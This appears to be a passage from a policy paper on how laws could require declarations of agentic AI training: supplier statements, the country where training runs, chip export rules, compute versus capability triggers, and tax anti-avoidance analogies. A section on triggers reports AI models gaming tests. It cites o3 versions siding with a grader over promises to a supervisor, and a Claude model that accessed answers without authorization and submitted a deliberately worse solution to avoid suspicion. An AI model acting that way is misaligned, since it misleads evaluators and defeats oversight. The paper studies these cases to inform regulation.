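To reach those, the rule could require each supplier to give its customer a signed statement, and each customer to pass the statements up the chain. The company that places the model on the market would have to collect the statements and file them with its own declaration. That company has the most leverage because it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't provide a statement. In the license case, it would need a statement from the independent company even if that company had not acted on its behalf.

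| Company | What its statement should cover |
|---|---|
| Environment builder | The tools, the typical number of steps and how the grader works |
| Seller of recorded sessions | Whether people or a model produced them, and how that model was trained |
| Seller of a reward model | The examples it learned from and the behavior it rewards |
| Firm that trains the weights | The method, the computation, and the exact weights it received and returned |
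| Company that releases the model | All of its suppliers and how it used each product |

The last row is necessary because suppliers often don't know what happens to their products. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning versus producing example sessions, the founder said this would be hard to answer. A supplier can therefore describe the environment but not the amount of training done in it. An inspector could compare the supplier's account with the developer's declaration. A developer that had bought thousands of multi-step tasks but declared no agentic training would have to explain what it did with them.

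The duty also has to cover models that a company keeps for its own use, or a developer could avoid collecting statements by not releasing the agent. It needs a cutoff for old and public material whose makers are unknown or no longer in business. The developer could write "unknown" for this material, as for adapters without a history.

### Small suppliers and trade secrets

Small suppliers would object that they can't afford a compliance department, which is reasonable for a firm with nine employees. A duty that only large vendors could meet would also push laboratories to buy from Mercor or build everything themselves. But exempting firms by headcount would exempt Halluminate, whose environments four leading laboratories use. It would be better to keep the form short. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, enough to cover the cost of writing a few pages of description, and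 a vendor that sells one environment to several laboratories can reuse the same statement. The rule could exempt sales below a fixed amount per customer each year, provided that customers still list the purchases.

Secrecy is the more serious objection. Ooak's contracts forbid it to name its customers, and laboratories tell it only what it needs to know, because a request for a certain kind of data can show rivals where a laboratory is trying to improve. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which suggests how much laboratories will pay for an advantage. A file listing every supplier and task would also attract thieves. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor has already lost Meta's business over a data breach.

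New York's act is a partial model for protecting trade secrets. A developer may remove them from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A declaration rule could require even less to be published, because declarations are mainly for inspectors. Suppliers could file their statements directly with the regulator and give customers only a reference number to enter on their own forms. This would keep laboratories from learning how a vendor's grader works and vendors from learning what else a laboratory had bought. The law would also have to override confidentiality clauses that forbid suppliers from naming their customers to the regulator.

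## Does it matter in which country a stage is run?

A regulator may have no power to demand a statement from a supplier in another country, and the same difficulty arises when the developer itself trains abroad. If the developer in the running example ran its first three stages at home and the agentic stage in a rented foreign data center, a court might have to decide whether the invented rule covers the agentic stage, because the rule doesn't specify a territory.

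Drafters can base the duty to declare training on where the computing happens, where the developer is established, or where people buy or use the model.

| The duty depends on | Foreign agentic stage is covered if | It drops out if |
|---|---|---|
| Place of computing | The host country has the same rule | The developer picks a host without one |
| Developer's home country | The developer runs the stage itself | A foreign affiliate or contractor runs it |
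| Market | The finished agent goes on sale in the regulator's territory | The agent stays in-house or supplies only data or weights |

A duty tied to the computers' location helps inspectors most, because they can enter the building and compare its logs with the declaration. But a stage of training is easy to move. A model with 40 billion weights at two bytes each fits in an 80-gigabyte file, and the developer only has to copy the file, rent chips in another country and copy the result back. Moving a head office is much harder, and giving up a large market may cost even more.

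### Where the three texts apply

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that places a model on the EU market has the same duties whether it trained the model in Dublin or Singapore. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU to keep the documentation and answer the authorities. According to the Act's preamble, a provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, regardless of where it trained the model. In the running example, moving the agentic stage abroad would therefore not change the European count, provided the developer sells the finished model in the EU.

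SB 53 is less clear, because neither its definition of a frontier developer nor its definition of deployment mentions California. California courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, so a foreign developer could object to reporting a model that it trained and released abroad. That objection would be weak from a developer that had its head office in California or offered the model to Californians. In those cases the place of training should matter little, because the statute counts computation wherever it happens.

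MIRI's draft treaty makes each member responsible for the companies within its jurisdiction. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, even when it rents computers elsewhere. A member state might therefore be responsible for a run that one of its companies carried out in a nonmember country, although inspectors could not visit the site without that country's consent.

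### What a market rule misses

A rule tied to the market does not apply until a model reaches that market. The AI Act's preamble excludes purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The agent from the foreign data center would probably qualify if it tests research ideas and only the developer's own staff use it.

A model can also shape a European product without being sold in Europe. A foreign affiliate could train an agent, record 5,000 of its sessions (about as many as Kimi-Dev needed), and send the recordings to the developer, which would train its European model to imitate them. Under the European counting rules already described, the agent's training would clearly count only if the affiliate sent the agent's weights to be merged into the European model, rather than recordings. Even then, the authorities might learn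 only how much computing the affiliate did, and the records of what the agent practiced would stay with a company that has no duties in Europe.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The clearest case in which the location of training affected liability is a copyright case. In 2023, Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court of England and Wales. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. British copyright law restricts copying only when it happens in the United Kingdom, and Stability replied that it had trained the model elsewhere. The court let the claim go to trial because the facts were in dispute. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had not found evidence of training in Britain and withdrew the claim. It also dropped a claim about Stable Diffusion's output,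 after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

Getty kept a claim about the model itself. Under the statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. This test could make a company liable in Britain for training abroad. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, which could include downloadable weights. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only limited findings of trademark infringement, over watermarks in images from early versions of the model.

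Getty is asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in Britain, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a preview of the hearing by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If Getty succeeds, a company could be liable in Britain for a model because of how it trained that model in another country.

Stability was established in Britain and offered its model there, but the training claim still failed because it depended on where the copying took place. The court's reasoning about the weights also matters for declarations, because weights contain no record of where or how a developer trained them. Inspecting an imported model therefore cannot replace a duty on its seller to describe that history. Getty litigated for more than two years before establishing that it could not prove where the copying took place. A declaration of where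 each stage was run would have given the location at the start.

### Chinese training abroad

Companies move training across borders, and the best-documented reason is access to chips. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced processors to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report. In early November some were trying to reserve more before Washington closed this loophole. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes "train abroad, run at home" as a common compromise, in which a company trains in a foreign data center and answers its users' requests from data centers in China. The article also reports that contracted data-center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end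 of 2023 to more than 2,300, but that capacity serves many kinds of customer, so it does not measure Chinese training.

The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in July of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios called this a breach of export rules. The Chinese article, by contrast, considers remote rental in general mostly lawful under the rules of the time, because they controlled the movement of goods. It lists exceptions, including rental by companies on a US blacklist and the use of a foreign shell company to hide who controls the customer.

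The US has since changed those rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The license requirement therefore depends on the home country of the data center's customer, although the Bureau enforces it by controlling the supply of chips. Data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

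According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in US export law, and applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The law firm calls some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so the dispute over past rentals is not settled.

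A limit of this size would miss much agentic training. One Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips could finish the running example's agentic stage of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP in about three and a half days. The rule suits the very large runs it was written for, but people enforcing a declaration rule could not rely on it to find a stage this small.

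Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, as well as the supply and transfer of chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still before the Senate in mid-November. The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies based in the United States. The rule is already affecting supply. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on December 1 that Nvidia had told local partners of a temporary suspension of shipments.

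### Moves to avoid disclosure

The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule should stop companies from circumventing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". Those restrictions concern technology, not information about training. Companies also have ordinary reasons to choose a foreign site, such as cheap electricity and low rents.

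There is no documented case of a developer moving a stage of training to another country to keep it out of a declaration. Developers have had little reason to, because no law yet requires them to declare agentic training and Europe's existing duties apply wherever the training took place. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave under a stricter rule, especially since a successful move would be hard to discover.

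Lobbyists predict that companies will move training in response to other laws. In March 2026 the British government dropped a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The trade body techUK argued that dropping the plan would push training to the United States. techUK is an interested party, but Getty's abandoned claim shows why a developer might move training abroad.

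A company that runs a training stage abroad to get chips may fear that a government will object to its chip supply. That gives it a reason to keep the site secret, and it may then omit the stage from its declaration too. A declaration rule should therefore require the location of every stage, whatever the developer's reason for choosing it.

### Declaring all stages worldwide

The simplest remedy is to require a full declaration before a model can be sold. The seller would have to list every stage of the model's training, whatever the country or company, and the training of any other model whose weights or recorded sessions were used to make it. This would cover a foreign affiliate that trains an agent and sends back only recordings of its sessions.

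The main objection is that a regulator could not check the foreign entries. Its inspectors have no right to enter a data center in another country, and the host government may not let the records leave. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The regulator could still refuse the sale, or treat an unverified stage as unknown and test the model as a possible agent. A large market such as the EU could probably insist on such terms, but developers might stay out of a small market that did. The developer's home country would also need to impose a separate duty to cover agents that the developer keeps for itself.

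### Recognizing foreign inspections

Regulators could instead accept each other's inspections. If a developer trained in two countries, each stage would be inspected once, by officials who can enter the building where it ran, and every participating regulator would receive the results. This would spare developers repeated visits and limit how many people see their code.

One lenient inspector could undermine the whole system. A government that wants to attract data centers or protect a national champion has an incentive to approve declarations quickly, and developers would have an incentive to train there. Even honest inspectors might use different definitions, with one classifying training with a code interpreter as agentic and another calling it reasoning. MIRI's draft deals with mistrust by using both American and Chinese inspectors, who, as rivals, have good reason to check each other's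 work carefully. But sending two teams to every run would be hard in a system with many members.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Neither remedy works against a country that refuses to take part and whose developers do not need foreign customers. MIRI's draft would have its members deny such countries AI chips, so that large training runs could happen only where inspectors can see them. The November rule is a unilateral version of this. It also puts pressure on third countries, because the Bureau may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

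Agentic training may need too few chips for denying them to a country to work. Starting from a pre-trained model, 16 H100s could complete the example's agentic stage in about 24 weeks at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. Developers have already published the weights of many such models. Keeping every group of 16 chips out of a country would be extremely difficult. According to AsiaOne, US prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. The defendants have not been convicted. Denial also gives the country a stronger reason to make its own chips and no reason to disclose what it does with them.

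A coalition could let companies in nonmember countries buy or rent chips if they declared their training and admitted inspectors, and cut off their access if they stopped. This offer would be worth less to a country that can make good chips itself, and the coalition could not easily take back chips it had already sold.

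## Should the duty to declare follow the method or the capability?

The invented rule requires a declaration when a developer uses a particular method, agentic reinforcement learning, with more than a set amount of computation. Drafters could instead base the duty on computation alone, on what the finished model can do, or on the company's size or activity. Each of these triggers is a proxy for whether someone has made an autonomous general agent. When a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails, LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this a "governance misspecification problem".

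The table compares the four triggers by what officials observe, when they can know it, and whether the trigger still works if a developer relabels, splits, delays or outsources its training.

| Trigger | What officials observe | When they can know it | Relabeling | Splitting | Delay | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Tasks, tools and rewards | Before training | Works if the rule describes tasks, not names | Works if there is no minimum size | Works if the duty continues after certification | Works if suppliers make statements |
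| Compute | Amount of computation | Estimate before, measurement after | Works | Works if runs are added up | Works if the count continues | Works if other firms' training counts |
| Capability | Performance on tests | After training | Works | Works | Works if tests are repeated | Works |
| Company | Spending, revenue or use of chips | Every year | Mostly works | Works | Works | Fails if the other firm is small and independent |

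A capability test is the hardest to avoid because it applies however the model gained its abilities. But it comes last, after the agent exists, and it measures only what a model can do.

### Rewards and what a model pursues

The main argument for a method trigger is that training by reward can change what a model pursues, and tests may not reveal the change. One model may do what its developer intended, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

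Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

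An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks, the later versions also sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

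Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. The basic mechanism resembles natural selection, and a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes it:

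change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and w is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov, the covariance, is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a guess about what the grader checks, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If an update makes every success 10% more probable and every failure 10% less probable, the share of attempts with a guess rises from 50% to 51%, although no reward depended on guessing. Over thousands of updates, small increases like this can make guessing a habit.

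*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a very small model trained with GRPO to choose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits became more common if they correlated with higher reward and rarer if they correlated with lower reward, although the reward formula included none of them.

The evidence from large models is still limited. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' test on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward training doesn't always have this effect.

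The o3 experiment also doesn't separate the effects of agentic training from those of other reward-based training. If anything, it is a reason to widen the invented rule to cover reasoning reinforcement learning, which the rule exempts. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about variety, a declaration should also state how many kinds of environment the developer used, since two runs with the same amount of computation could have quite different effects on what the model pursues.

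### Lists of approved techniques

A rule that names the methods to be declared can always miss a new one. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues reverse the burden with a list of approved techniques that a technical body would maintain. A developer would have to get a new technique added to the list before using it in a run above 10²² FLOP. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions.

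A developer would gain nothing by declaring an agent's training under a name like Fair Multi-Level Preference Optimization, because the treaty forbids unlisted methods.

However, the draft uses the list mainly to catch research on new algorithms. An unfamiliar technique in the training code would be evidence of forbidden research. Agentic reinforcement learning is now familiar, and GRPO and DPO would both be obvious candidates for the list. A developer could then use either to train an agent without departing from the list. To control agentic training, each entry would have to specify the tasks as well as the algorithm, for example "GRPO on single written answers, without tools".

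An approved list would also be very burdensome in a field that produces new training methods every month. Most of them are harmless, but the technical body would have to examine each one that a developer wanted to use at scale. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would reduce the work somewhat. A declaration rule could use a milder version, in which developers may use any technique but must declare training that isn't on a list of exempt kinds. A developer using an unlisted method would then have to file a form but wouldn't have to wait for approval.

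### Computation after Anthropic's disclosure

Computation became the usual trigger because developers can estimate it before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance. In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

A compute threshold can miss a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047. o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, but the bill, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, almost certainly would not have covered it.

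Stronger evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

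If Anthropic counts computation as California's SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models were below the law's threshold and did not need a report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs by itself could miss capable models and that the company has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring in more of its models than of theirs.

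The lower figure would need further cuts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold has to fall tenfold about every two years to keep covering equally capable models. If agentic training improves as quickly, then in about ten months a developer could get the same capability as the running example's agentic stage, which used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, with less than the invented rule's 10²³ FLOP.

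Even a threshold that fell on schedule would identify large models rather than agents. The agentic stage in the example is about a four-hundredth of California's threshold and a fortieth of the one Anthropic proposes. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. This proposal has the same limitation because, as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The developer in the example would report the same loss with or without its agentic stage.

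### Testing what a model can do

Researchers often express agentic ability as a length of time. They time skilled people on many tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

p(t) = σ( b (log h − log t) )

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, σ again turns any number into a probability, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. Other tests check whether a model can do particular things autonomously, such as set up a working copy of itself on another computer.

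A rule could require a declaration for any model with a time horizon above, say, one working day. Such a test is getting harder to keep up to date. METR, an American organization that measures time horizons, reported in November that models' abilities in AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One difficulty is that testing a horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take skilled people several weeks.

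Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has the equal steps of a thermometer. A trigger for declaration doesn't need equal steps, only a fixed test and a pass mark. But Lewis also argues that every test measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. This does affect a trigger, because a model could do well or badly on the chosen tasks for reasons that have little to do with how it performs elsewhere.

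European law already regulates some models by capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it must consider criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. It could therefore designate the model in the running example, which used less than half the threshold. But a competent agent that trailed the most advanced models would probably escape designation. Designation also comes after the fact and brings duties to assess and reduce risk, not a duty to declare agentic training as such.

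Test results depend on the software around the model. For example, Kimi-Dev's score on the same bugs rose by about 12 points when the software could choose among many patches. A developer that wanted a low score could test its model with poor software.

A model can also perform below its ability in a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Højmark and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a choice between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and sided with the user.

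Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, its developer has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful now, because governments and the public still learn much of what they know about the risks from developers' own research. A regulator could reduce the problem by running the tests itself, when it chooses and with the best software available.

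### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by basing regulation on the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators understand spending better than they understand training methods. American law regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly, but it regulates drugs one product at a time.

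Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let others build powerful models, or combine several small models into a system more dangerous than any one of them. A rule that covered the whole company could address both. It would also make splitting and relabeling pointless, since a covered developer would have to declare every stage of training, whatever its name or size.

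The $1 billion limit works poorly for this purpose because making an agent from an existing model is cheap. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed and the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the agentic stage in the running example would cost roughly $130,000, less than a seven-thousandth of the limit. A small firm could start from an open model and owe no declaration. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude small firms to spare startups and focus officials' attention on the frontier. That makes sense for a law about the most powerful systems, but much less sense for a rule against building agents.

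The burden on small firms is also central to the dispute over Anthropic's proposed threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November that a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could raise costs for smaller developers and favor the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had written that a draft bill with this limit would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Limiting the duty to large companies answers much of this objection, but it exempts small firms that make agents.

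A company trigger can also depend on activity. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% on research into capabilities and 19% on serving customers, and states separately how much of the customer work it trains on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of similar figures for one company, and also measures how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. An inspector could compare such totals with the company's training declarations, though the totals wouldn't identify an agent.

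The categories would also need protection from relabeling. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. They also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing AI progress as a whole, but it would be a mistake here because a little agentic training can change a model a great deal.

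### One hundred models

No single trigger is reliable, so drafters may want to combine two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator has to sort 100 models, 20 agents and 80 tools. A form about training methods misses 25% of the agents and wrongly flags 10% of the tools. A capability test misses 20% of the agents and wrongly flags 12.5% of the tools. The example assumes that the form and the test make their mistakes independently.

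| A declaration is compulsory if | Agents missed (of 20) | Tools flagged by mistake (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| The form flags the model | 5 | 8 |
| The test flags the model | 4 | 10 |
| Either one does | 1 | 17 |
| Both do | 8 | 1 |

Whether "either" is the best rule depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer only has to complete a full declaration, 17 false alarms are tolerable because the rule misses one agent instead of four or five. If the law forbids the developer to release the model, the rule would keep 17 harmless products off the market, and the regulator should ask for stronger evidence first.

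The regulator can apply the "either" rule without testing every model. It can collect the form from all 100 developers, require declarations for the 23 models that the form flags, and test only the other 77. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $50,000, again invented figures. Compared with using the form alone, testing would find four more agents and raise nine more false alarms, at a total cost of $8.15 million, or about $2 million per additional agent. Testing is worth the money if an undeclared agent could do more than $2 million of harm, which seems likely for a capable general agent but not for one that books meetings.

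Adding the form to a regime that already tests every model is a much easier decision. If each form costs $10,000 to complete and check, the 100 forms cost $1 million, and the seven additional false alarms cost another $350,000. But the regulator saves $2.3 million on the 23 tests it no longer needs and finds three more agents.

These gains depend on the form and the test missing different models. There is some reason to expect that when developers are honest. A form about reinforcement learning would miss an agent that learned from recorded sessions, but a test might well catch it. A test with poor software would miss some agents whose developers had disclosed their training on the form. A developer that wanted to avoid a declaration would try to evade both. If all four agents that the test misses were also among the five that the form misses, the combined trigger would still miss four, and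 the form would add only false alarms.

The share of agents also matters. If only two of the 100 models were agents, the "either" rule would usually find both but would also flag about 21 tools. A regulator could flag fewer tools by exempting models too small to be capable agents, so a compute threshold is still useful. The threshold would have to be low, and it would have to fall as training became more efficient.

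## What can tax and financial law teach?

Whichever trigger drafters choose, a developer can look for an arrangement that its wording doesn't cover. Drafters can respond with a separate rule for every known gap, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* does. Besides its 15% rule for fine-tuning, the paper proposes that regulators assume a saving of up to ten times the training compute when a developer distills a model, and of 20% to 76% when a developer enlarges an existing one. Such rules are predictable, but they cover only techniques that their drafters knew about.

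Tax authorities have faced this problem for much longer. They add anti-avoidance rules, under which officials and courts judge an arrangement by its substance or purpose instead of its form. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law, defeats its aim and saves money. In one of its examples, the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, and seed producers switched to methods the rules didn't cover, using radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities.

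### Substance over form

The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor, and she wanted to sell those shares with little tax. On September 18, 1928, she created a third company, Averill, which received the shares three days later. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, took the shares and sold them for $133,333.33. The statute exempted corporate reorganizations, and each step fitted its definition. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against her. It set aside her motive and judged the transaction by what had happened. Averill had done no business and had served only to pass the shares to her.

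British courts were slower to look behind the form. In 1935 the House of Lords let the Duke of Westminster deduct payments to his gardener because he had replaced the man's wage with a formal covenant. That approach changed in 1981 with *Ramsay*, in which a farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme involving two equal loans. The company could lower the interest on one loan if it raised the interest on the other, which moved value from the first loan to the second. It claimed the loss and argued that the gain was exempt. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and found neither a gain nor a loss. Later courts have treated *Ramsay* mainly as a way of reading statutes. They work out what a provision was meant to cover, then ask whether the transaction, viewed realistically, falls within it.

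Suppose the developer in the running example declares its agentic stage as "preference optimization" because it used a DPO loss. A court that followed *Gregory* would disregard the label and ask whether the model had acted over several steps and seen the results. This approach is less useful for Chen and Yuille's method, in which the model proposes single actions that nobody carries out. The form matches the substance there, so the court would have to decide what the legislature meant by "agentic". Drafters could help by stating the rule's purpose in its text, such as revealing training that makes a model better at pursuing goals over many steps.

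### Treating several steps as one

American courts have three tests for combining formally separate steps into a single transaction. The table applies them to four agentic runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP that the developer planned together.

| Test | When a court combines the steps | The four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The parties had a formal obligation to complete every step | Separate, unless a contract covers all four |
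| Mutual interdependence | A step would have been fruitless without the others | Probably separate, since each run improves the model |
| End result | The steps were parts of a plan to reach one result | Combined, at 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

Only the end-result test clearly works, and it requires evidence that the developer planned all four runs from the start. If the developer had decided on each run only after liking the result of the one before, a court might treat all four as separate, although the finished model would be the same. A running total of agentic training would count all four runs in either case, without anyone having to prove what the developer planned.

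The end-result test is more useful where the counting rule has a gap. Suppose a rule counts each model's agentic training separately, and a developer trains four specialists that it plans to merge. A court could add their training together because the developer intended to produce the merged agent from the start.

### Economic substance

Section 7701(o) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 2010, sets two conditions for a transaction that a taxpayer relies on for a tax benefit. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have had a substantial non-tax purpose for it. The Tenth Circuit's *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026) concerns a shelter that failed this kind of scrutiny. The tax authority found that it lacked economic substance, disallowed a $78.5 million loss and assessed about $22 million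 in taxes and penalties.

An equivalent rule for training would disregard a division that had no meaningful effect or purpose apart from avoiding a declaration. But developers also stop runs for ordinary reasons, such as testing the model or changing the mix of tasks. A developer that wanted to avoid a declaration could nearly always cite one of these reasons, so a test that required avoidance to be the *only* purpose would almost never succeed. The first American condition, by contrast, could catch too many divisions. Splitting one long run into four may have no meaningful effect if it produces much the same model, but the same is true of many honest pauses.

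A better question is whether the developer would have stopped there without the threshold. The developer's records could help answer this. Training software keeps running averages that guide the size of each update, and developers usually plan how the learning rate will change during a run. If the "second run" picks up the saved averages and continues the same schedule, it is the first run resumed after a pause. A fresh schedule, new tasks and a decision based on test results would point to a separate project. Because mistakes are likely either way, combining runs should only create a duty to declare them, and any penalty should require further proof.

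### General anti-avoidance rules

Some countries have a general rule against tax avoidance that applies across a whole tax. The United Kingdom's, from 2013, covers only abusive arrangements. Under its "double reasonableness" test, an arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard entering into it as reasonable, given the aims of the tax provisions. This protects the taxpayer, because officials lose if reasonable people could disagree about the scheme. Officials must also seek the opinion of an independent advisory panel before they apply the rule. A court must take that opinion into account but doesn't have to follow it.

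Canada tightened its tax-avoidance rule in 2024. Previously, the rule didn't apply to a transaction carried out primarily for genuine reasons other than the tax benefit. Now it can apply if the benefit was one of the main purposes. A lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. The penalty is 25% of the tax benefit, but taxpayers can avoid it by disclosing the transaction.

Suppose the developer divides its agentic stage mainly to test the model between runs, but also chooses the size of each run to stay below 10²³ FLOP. Canada's old test would probably have protected the developer, and the new one probably would not. Under the British test, the result would depend on whether a reasonable engineer could defend the division. A panel of people who have trained large models could answer that question much better than a judge.

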